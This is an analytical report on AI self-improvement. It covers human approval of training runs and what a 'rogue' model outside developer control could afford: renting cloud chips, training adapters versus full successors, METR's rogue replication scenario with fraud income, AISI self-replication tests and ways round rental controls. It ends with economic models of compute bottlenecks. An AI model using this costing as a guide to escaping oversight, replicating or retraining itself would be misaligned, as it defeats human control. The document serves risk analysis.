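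Human checks also become a limit as AI speeds up the work around them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. For example, if writing code takes eight hours and review takes two, making the writing ten times as fast reduces the total from ten hours to 2.8, of which review takes two. A company that wants to go much faster then has to automate review or do less of it. Automated monitoring also uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

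Approving a large training run is different because developers do few of them. A company may accept millions of pieces of code in a year but can afford only a handful of runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If executives spend two days deciding whether to start a 145-day run, they add a little over 1% to the total time and keep control of a very large expense and of the company's next product. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have commercial reasons to have executives make this decision.

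Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call R&D automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They distinguish this from whether companies will automate it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. They also think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of such systems even after the technical conditions for self-sustaining progress are met.

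So far, developers mostly make these decisions under their own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rule that depends on a threshold may take effect late if a company and an outside reviewer can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. That would make a dangerous run harder to conceal, though evaluators who can report a run may not have the authority to stop it.

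Formal approval can also give people little control over a training run. Suppose AI agents choose the next model's design, write the training code, run the experiments and write the report recommending a full run. Executives could still refuse, as OpenAI's did for several weeks in August. But if they cannot judge the design themselves, they may in practice decide only how many chips to use and when to start. The old model would then have directed nearly all of its successor's training, even though people started it.

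Premise 4 is therefore already doubtful for small training jobs inside a developer, where an agent may need only an account and an unspent budget. It still holds for the largest runs because developers choose to keep the decision to start them. A developer could hand that decision to an agent by raising the agent's budget, without installing any new chips.

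## Retraining without the developer's compute

A model could also run outside its developer's control. Somebody might steal its weights, the developer might publish them, or the model might copy them out itself. Researchers call such a model rogue if nobody with authority over it directs it. A rogue model has no account on its developer's cluster, so it has to get chips elsewhere.

Cloud companies rent accelerators to large numbers of customers and do not normally decide what those customers compute. A rogue model that could pay would depend on the company's staff only as any other customer does. This weakens premise 4, which otherwise looks strongest here because few people would knowingly supply chips to a rogue model. How much the model could do with rented accelerators depends largely on the price, because the same money buys very different amounts of running and training.

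### What $1 million buys

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours on an H100. At the speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that is about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/700 of a training run the size of Grok 4's. At the more recent price of $2.74 reported by EconoTimes, $1 million buys 365,000 hours and 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/950 of such a run. That is still slightly more compute than was used to train Covenant-72B, and 1.7 times as much as was used for GPT-3.

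Suppose the rogue model has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them for each token. The table shows what the model could do with the money at $2.74 per chip-hour, given the memory needs worked out earlier.

| Use of the money | H100s needed at once | What $1 million pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 16 (two servers) | Two copies for a year, with $232,000 left over |
| Training an adapter | 32 (four servers) | About 475 days |
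| Post-training all the weights | At least 200 (25 servers) | At most 76 days |
| Pretraining a successor of the same size | At least 200 | 1.75 trillion tokens, about 9% of a 20-trillion-token run |

Running the model is cheap. Sixteen chips cost about $384,000 a year, or $280,000 at the lower price, and they can serve many agents at once, because the hardware can produce a token for every agent each time it reads the weights. The weights fill 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory. If each agent's working text takes up 7 gigabytes, the remaining 280 gigabytes can hold the text of 40 agents.

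Training an adapter is also cheap. On 10 million tokens, it would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which 32 chips could do in under three minutes at the assumed speed. Real training would be slower, but a whole day on those chips costs only about $2,100.

Post-training all of a model's weights is affordable on a small scale, but developers now do a great deal of it. If half of a Grok 4-sized run goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, $1 million buys about 1/1,900 of that reinforcement learning. A rogue model could therefore train itself for a particular purpose, but it could not come close to repeating its developer's post-training, let alone improving on it by the same methods.

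This budget is too small for pretraining. Even for this example, which takes far less compute than Grok 4 did, a full run on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $11.4 million. $1 million would pay for a full run of an older model such as GPT-3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-3 cost $2.1 million to train, and renting compute for the same number of FLOP would now cost about $600,000. However, a successor as weak as GPT-3 would be of no use to a rogue model.

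Research projects show what small training runs cost. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports 8 to 24 GPU-hours for each adapter it trained on a model with 0.6 billion weights. The GPUs were A100s, the generation before the H100, and even at the H100 price each adapter would cost at most $66. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to bargain, and a run took up to 192 GPU-hours, or about $530 at the same price. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-weight model to recover from its mistakes when operating a computer. The training used 64 GPUs for 18 hours, which would cost about $3,200. The researchers spent more, about $4,700, on a teacher model's attempts, which they needed for the training data.

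The successful run uses a small part of the compute in these projects, as it does at large developers. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports a total of about 3,000 GPU-hours, including comparisons and discarded debugging runs, which is nearly 16 times the longest single run. The experiments added to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* after peer review took about 4,200 GPU-hours. Either total would cost less than $12,000 at the H100 price, so a rogue model with $1 million could pay for many mistakes on small projects.

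### Whether a case about copies applies to training

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the best-known analysis of how far a rogue model could get, considers agents that obtain their own weights, earn money, buy compute and run more copies, which then earn more. It finds no decisive barrier to doing this at a large scale. It estimates that agents that captured 5% of the current takings from one common kind of email fraud would receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

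METR found no decisive barrier, but it assumed agents skilled enough to carry out every step competently and to keep most of their machines running while the authorities tried to shut them down. Such agents could still fail, since several moderate obstacles can add up. Its main question was how many copies could run, which leaves open whether the agents could make themselves more capable.

Suppose the agents have $240 million a year, enough to rent 10,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour. Those chips could run 625 copies of the trillion-weight model, with 16 chips per copy. If the agents used every chip for training all year, they would get about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the compute for a Grok 4-sized run. So an organisation of that size could afford serious training, though not on the scale of the leading developers.

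An AI system running 625 copies of itself on 10,000 chips could not simply switch those chips to training. The copies don't need one another to work, so they can be in 625 different places, and if the authorities close one site, the others carry on. Training all the weights, even with DiLoCo, takes groups of at least 200 chips with fast connections inside each group. The chips would therefore form at most 50 groups, each larger and easier to notice than a site running one copy. Losing a group would also do more damage, because the system would lose at least a fiftieth of its training capacity and all the group's work since the last exchange.

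Training also competes with earning. A copy that does paid work brings in money every hour, while a chip that trains brings in nothing until the new model is ready. If each working chip earns *r* dollars per hour and every chip costs *c*, the agents can use at most a share *f* of their chips for training without losing money:

*(1 − f) · r = c*, so *f = 1 − c/r*

If AI systems rent a chip for $2.74 and earn $4 from it, they have 32% of their earnings left after rent. If they earn only $3, they have 9% left. They could save this money for a large training run, but they would need enough to rent chips that earn nothing during the run, possibly for months.

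Reinforcement learning would make the switch easier. Scattered groups of 16 chips could generate attempts at tasks while a larger central group updated the weights, much as INTELLECT-2's network did. Having many running copies would therefore help with this kind of training. The central group would still need at least 200 well-connected chips and would have to send out the new weights regularly.

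METR's conclusion therefore applies almost unchanged to adapters, because 32 chips are enough to train one. It applies to full post-training only if the agents can also get and keep larger clusters. It gives little support to the idea that they could pretrain a leading successor, because a group with hundreds of millions of dollars a year would still have too little money and too few chips in one place.

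### Tests of self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills METR's scenario requires. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model needs to copy itself to other machines and keep running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* called this improvement particularly concerning.

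The 11 evaluations cover four areas:

- obtaining the model's weights
- obtaining compute
- copying the model onto that compute
- keeping access to it

The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

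The four areas don't include training, so a model could pass every test by running an exact copy of itself, without being able to improve the copy. AISI measures simplified AI research separately, as another of its autonomy skills. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore evidence about whether a model could obtain chips, but very weak evidence about what it could do with them. PostTrainBench is better evidence on that question, and its agents fell well short of what developers achieve.

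A high average success rate also overstates the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four about 13% of the time. Being able to retry would improve its chances, but outside a test a failed attempt may alert somebody. AISI judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where the tasks are harder and the model has to avoid detection throughout. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

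These results are more than a year old, and developers have replaced the models AISI tested. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so the models' difficulty with real systems is less reassuring than it was. That break-in did not involve a model setting itself up on rented chips and training there.

### Starting from open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has already paid for the pretraining. Anyone who can run the model can also change it, and AISI notes that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Publishing the weights therefore removes most of the cost in premise 2. In the example above, a rogue model that started from published weights would avoid the $11.4 million cost of pretraining the trillion-weight model.

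The gap between running and training also matters less for smaller models. A model with 35 billion weights, the size used in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, takes up 35 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and runs on one H100. Training all its weights at 16 bytes each takes 560 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H100s if the program keeps activations small. That server costs about $22 an hour, so $1 million would pay for it for more than five years. Retraining a model of this size therefore doesn't require a large cluster, and the cost of chips doesn't support premise 4.

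An open model running as a rogue agent has its own weights from the start and can train a copy of itself. If a closed model escapes without its weights, perhaps as an agent that still calls its developer's servers, it could train an open model to take over its work. This would be successor training, though the successor would probably be worse than the original. Using other organisations' data up to late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were between four and eight months behind closed ones. The four-month figure comes from an index of standard benchmarks, and the eight-month figure comes from METR's long software and research tasks, which are closer to what a rogue model would have to do.

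Developers of open models usually publish post-trained versions as well as base models, and those versions already contain the easy gains that agents made in PostTrainBench. To train a better successor, a rogue model would have to find improvements the developer missed, with much less compute for experiments. It might still succeed on a narrow skill, as agents did on function calling. A model trained to be better at one kind of paid work could earn more, which would pay for more training. Nobody has tested whether repeating this cycle would lead to general improvement or stop after a few rounds, as EURISKO did.

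### Restricting rented chips

The main objection to all this is that governments and cloud companies could keep a rogue model from renting compute, for example by checking customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are and to report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would not cover a rogue model that trained only adapters, because it applies only to training large models.

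Restrictions on Chinese companies give some idea of how well wider controls could work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The instruction was verbal and covers only new contracts, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Data centres in South-East Asia must also use Nvidia's tracking software to become official partners. Nvidia supplies most of the world's accelerators and can evidently set conditions for the businesses that rent them out.

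The US government will now require its permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The government will also clamp down worldwide on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to chips they are not allowed to buy.

So far these measures have made chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without cutting them off. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and that Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. A server rack with B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. If a rogue model had to pay a similar premium on rent, its $1 million would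 buy only about 78,000 H100-hours. That would be too little for much post-training of a trillion-weight model but enough to train hundreds of adapters.

Restrictions on one group of customers can lower the price of compute for others. According to The Business Times, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers now have spare capacity, and an index of B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour to $7.19 in November. Any customer that the rules don't identify, including an AI system, would benefit from the lower price.

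Renting chips would be harder for a rogue model than for Chinese companies in some ways and easier in others. Tencent is a large, legal business that can sign a long lease and take a dispute to court. A cloud provider that discovered it was renting to a rogue model could end the job at once, and would have good reason to. But to stop a customer that wants 16 chips, rather than the 100,000 Tencent wants, a government would have to make every provider check everyone who rents a couple of servers, including providers in countries with little interest in enforcing the rule. Controls are therefore most likely to work against large clusters, which full retraining also needs. Renting more chips would also leave more payments and accounts for investigators to find.

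### Competing for chips and customers

Even without restrictions, a rogue model has to outbid other customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that providers had no GPUs of any type left to rent at short notice. On-demand prices have been volatile since. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an index by Ornn, a platform for trading compute, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. For agents that earn $4 per chip-hour, that rise would cut the share of chips they can afford to use for training from 33% to 18%, and agents that earn $3 could no longer cover their rent.

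Legitimate buyers also have trouble getting compute. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes start-ups struggling to compete with industry giants for it, and new brokers that find them short-term contracts. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that cloud providers were using all the computing capacity Nvidia had supplied. She also said that some long-term contracts for H100-generation chips had renewed at up to twice the original price, while the price of AI output per token had fallen by nearly 60% since May.

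Legitimate companies can charge less per token than a rogue model because they have newer chips, more efficient models, and enough scale to keep every chip busy. A rogue model selling its work from a few rented servers has to match their prices without those advantages. It can turn to crime, but it would face competition there too, because criminals can also use stronger models.

One reply is that a rogue model only has to earn more than it pays to rent compute, which doesn't require leading the market. Unlike a legitimate developer, it has no past research or training to pay for. If its weights came from a leading model, it would start out as good as its competitors.

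A rogue model that didn't improve would soon lose that advantage. By AISI's estimate, anyone could run an open model of about the same ability, perhaps within eight months. The rogue model would have to improve just to keep its income, while competing against developers with vastly more compute. By Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes. A rogue model might survive by finding work that others neglect or by running on very little compute, but it is hard to see how it could overtake developers that are also using AI to speed up their research.

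A rogue model would have a better chance of catching up if those developers stopped. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 lasted weeks, which is too short to matter much, but a pause of several years would give it enough time. A government able to enforce such a pause could probably restrict rented chips as well, but a company with known offices and an enormous data centre would be much easier to stop than a few hundred chips spread across several countries.

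## Whether fixed compute would stop AI-driven improvement

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines how a software intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed amount of hardware. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these improve the software again. Eth and Davidson do not expect hardware to stay fixed, but they assume it does to see what the software loop could do alone. The two main obstacles they name are the limited compute for experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of models.

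AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company with fixed hardware has to divide it between running those systems and running their experiments.

### The sceptic's argument

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the case against such an explosion before he answers it. It has four premises:

1. Researchers cannot work out by thought alone whether a new method will improve a model. They have to run experiments.
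2. Experiments need compute, and the amount of compute is fixed.
3. Better or more numerous researchers can use the compute more carefully, but past a certain point they cannot replace it.
4. Good ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

If all four are true, research speeds up at first, as the AI researchers cut out wasteful experiments. It then reaches a top speed before slowing down.

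How high the top speed is depends on premise 3. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, which Davidson applies to AI research:

*Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is research labour from people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the research depends on compute.

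The parameter *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1, enough labour makes up for any shortage of compute. As *ρ* approaches 0, the formula becomes *Y = K^α · L^(1 − α)*, in which extra labour always helps but each addition helps less. When *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can raise output. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, *σ = 1/(1 − ρ)*, instead of *ρ*. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution after the assumption that *σ* never changes.

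With a negative *ρ*, the term *L^ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, *Y* approaches *α^(1/ρ)* but cannot exceed it, however much labour is added. Davidson gives the two inputs equal weight, so the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ). The table shows how quickly research would approach it.

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
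| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to *ρ*, rising from twice today's pace at −1 to about a thousand times today's pace at −0.1. Even the lower ceilings would not stop progress. At six times today's pace, the first two months would bring a year's worth of improvement, and premise 4 would slow progress only later.

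Equal weights are a generous assumption. If companies divide their spending sensibly, *α* should match compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds for leading companies. With *α* = 2/3, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at *ρ* = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at *ρ* = −0.2.

### An estimate from factories

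Nobody had measured *ρ* for AI research when the argument began, so sceptics borrowed an estimate from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. That corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Epoch AI concludes that with inputs this complementary, a software-only explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure, but a ceiling of five or six times today's pace, combined with ideas that keep getting harder to find, would lead to a similar conclusion.

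Epoch AI found that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, with each growing by a factor of three or four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it does not show whether clever researchers could have made the same progress with fewer. Over several decades, programming tools have automated much of the routine work in research without an explosion in results. One would expect this if the remaining tasks limited progress, but none of those tools could replace a researcher.

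Epoch AI calls all of this evidence low-quality. It considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default because complementary inputs are common in the rest of the economy, but it does not rule out that AI research is an exception.

### Davidson's replies

Several of Davidson's replies are reasons to distrust the factory figure. Economists have trouble measuring *ρ* even in manufacturing, where their estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. They typically observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. In the formula, doubling labour with fixed capital multiplies output by 1.38 at *ρ* = −0.4, by 1.40 at −0.2 and by 1.41 at 0, so data covering only a twofold change can hardly distinguish a sixfold ceiling on output from no ceiling.

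The estimates also tend to be higher when economists look at longer periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Factories take years to reorganise. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run figure, close to zero, would apply almost from the start. This is plausible for the way they plan and write code, but they would still have to wait for experimental results to learn which new way of working was better.

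Factory data also doesn't measure the effect of workers becoming cleverer, which is central to the scenario. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is weak evidence, but if good judgement about which experiment to run speeds up progress this much, a company can do a lot more with the same chips.

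Davidson also finds low ceilings on the speed of progress implausible. After talking to AI researchers, he doubts that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make progress only ten times as fast, and he is sceptical even of a limit of 30. Such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failures early and make every part of the software more efficient. A sceptic need not accept this, because the dispute is about how far such measures could go, and Davidson himself says it would be reasonable to argue for a low top speed.

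The reply he ranks highest is that researchers need only one way to improve AI without large experiments. For example, they might get far by improving scaffolds or by having models produce better training data. Those routes still require compute, as the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search for a better scaffold showed.

### Whether experiments would get cheaper

A stronger reply to the sceptic is that fixed compute can support more experiments as training becomes more efficient. If researchers make training ten times as efficient, a model of a given ability takes a tenth of the compute to train, so the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on such models. In the formula, *K* rises from 1 to 10. With *ρ* = −0.4 and a thousand times today's labour, the pace is then 39 times today's instead of 4.9. The ceiling rises from 5.7 to 57, and each further improvement in efficiency raises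 it again.

Better software does not guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas are also getting harder to find. The outcome depends on the return to research, *r*, defined so that doubling all research inputs eventually makes software 2^*r* times as efficient. If better software increases every input in proportion, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year and its staff by 2.3, while algorithmic efficiency in the field grew by about 3. In natural logarithms, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Weighting the inputs by their shares of spending gives

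*r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96*

If experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour does, the loop is almost exactly at the threshold between accelerating and fading. If the number of experiments stays fixed and *ρ* is 0, only labour grows, and labour accounts for a third of the inputs. The relevant figure is then about 0.32, and progress slows even though the formula has no ceiling. If *ρ* is negative instead, extra labour eventually contributes nothing.

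This contradicts Davidson, who thinks that returns are comfortably high enough for acceleration if *ρ* is 0. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as research effort. Eth and Davidson counted researchers and found that software had improved faster than their numbers grew. Those researchers also had far more compute each year, and leaving it out makes research look more productive. Ho and Whitfill's figure covers only one company, whose staff also used ideas from universities. People and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities, so including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also made estimates for three areas of AI from the number of published papers, and their central values were above 1 before they accounted for compute. All these figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with either acceleration or no acceleration.

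A sceptic can also deny that experiments needing less compute would help. As algorithms improve, a company trains more capable models, and it may learn little about them from experiments on models as weak as last year's. On this view, it needs experiments close in size to its largest training runs. If each takes 1% of the company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become.

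Davidson gives two reasons why algorithmic progress may not require near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may be able to predict how a method will work in a large model from tests on much smaller ones. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, which has reduced the number of near-frontier experiments possible. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it has.

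The historical answer is good evidence against a strict version of the sceptic's claim, that progress is proportional to the number of large experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have partly made up for the loss of large experiments. Ho and Whitfill also consider the evidence for a steady rate of progress quite weak, and think reasoning models may have sped up progress. A change in the rate could therefore be hard to see in the data.

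### What Davidson concluded

Davidson thinks that *ρ* for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he argues, compute would hardly matter early in an explosion but might well stop it later, after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula supports him less than this suggests, because with a thousand times today's labour, research would go 32 times as fast as today at *ρ* = 0 but only ten times as fast at −0.2.

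In an April 2025 research note that he called rough, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%, and described the numbers as very tentative. He defined such an explosion as effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) growing by a factor of at least 100,000 in less than a year without additional hardware.

Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year would take about ten and a half years to grow that much, so Davidson's definition requires an average pace more than ten times as fast. Under the simple formula, that pace is impossible if *ρ* = −0.4, and if *ρ* = −0.2 it requires more than a thousand times today's labour, even without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Experiments that needed less compute would relax both limits. A company could make several years' progress in one year and still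 fall well short of Davidson's definition.

### Data from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI research. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys much more compute per researcher. A company that needs them in fixed proportions hardly changes the mix. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, the relationship is

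*ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant*

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of compute. Suppose the wage doubles relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 1, compute per employee also doubles. With an elasticity of 2.58, it grows sixfold, and with an elasticity of 0, it does not change.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes. In Davidson's notation, *ρ* is about 0.6. At that value, fixed compute puts no ceiling on progress, and AI researchers could keep improving AI without more chips.

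The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is *x · K/T*, where *T* is the compute used for training and *x* adjusts for what the company can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full run is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. Better algorithms do not change *K/T*, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full runs by the same proportion. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Taken literally, an elasticity of 0 means that adding AI researchers, however many, would not speed up a company's progress unless it could also run more near-frontier experiments.

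| | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Relation to labour | Strong substitutes | Strong complements |
| Limit on the pace of research with fixed hardware | None | About today's pace |

The same spending data can suggest either that compute can replace researchers or that large experiments are indispensable, depending on whether we look at the price of a FLOP or the price of a large experiment. FLOPs became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more compute per employee that it took a growing share of their spending, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these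 experiments, as they would if they could not do without them.

The data are not good enough to show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. Training compute then appears on both sides of the second equation, and the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcounts moved with relative prices after allowing for the growth in training. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The 2024 ratio is also uncertain, since Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year.

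The first result is also less certain than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would make the inputs weak complements. With equal weights, the corresponding ceiling is about 325 times today's pace, which would hardly limit progress in practice. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the elasticity was 1.49, but the standard error was 0.67, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1.

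Both versions assume that all researchers are equally good, so they do not address Davidson's point about cleverer ones. They also assume that *x* is constant. If AI researchers became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, *x* would rise and the same chips could run a larger number of useful experiments.

### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, took a different approach in September 2026. Instead of estimating how well labour can replace compute, they asked how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

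- the return to research, which is the *r* of Ho and Whitfill's calculation
- the growth in research effort that results from a more capable model
- the growth in capability that results from more efficient algorithms

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

For the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the slope of the index against training compute across many models, which is about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. A threefold increase in efficiency therefore adds about seven points. If *e* is the rise in research effort for each additional point, the condition is

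*1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15*

In other words, each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

To see how close AI has come, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The two are 16 points apart. At the time of the earlier model, studies had not shown convincingly that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

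*ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087*

or about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's own estimates and labour is only one part of research. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model, Opus 4.8.

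Other corrections would bring the gain per point closer to the threshold. Spreading the gain evenly hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Staff later reported a twelvefold gain for Anthropic's most capable internal model. By the same method, that gain would reach the threshold only if the model were no more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is presumably further ahead.

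The threshold depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of threefold per year, which was estimated for pretraining alone. They also list two estimates that cover all stages of training. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effect per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
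|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. They note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

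The same paper can be used for a check that does not rely on staff surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers of the same quality. To get the effect on total research effort, multiply this figure by the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30% more researchers, and the whole budget if it is worth 15%. No company has published the share, but a company with fixed hardware could raise it only by taking compute or money from something else, such as experiments.

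Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, more compute speeds up progress but does not affect whether improvements amplify one another, so fixed compute would slow the loop without stopping it. But Burtsev also allows for potential gains that never reach the next AI model, for example because there is too little capacity for experiments. If AI researchers produced ideas faster than the company could test them, fixed compute could weaken the feedback enough to take it below the threshold.

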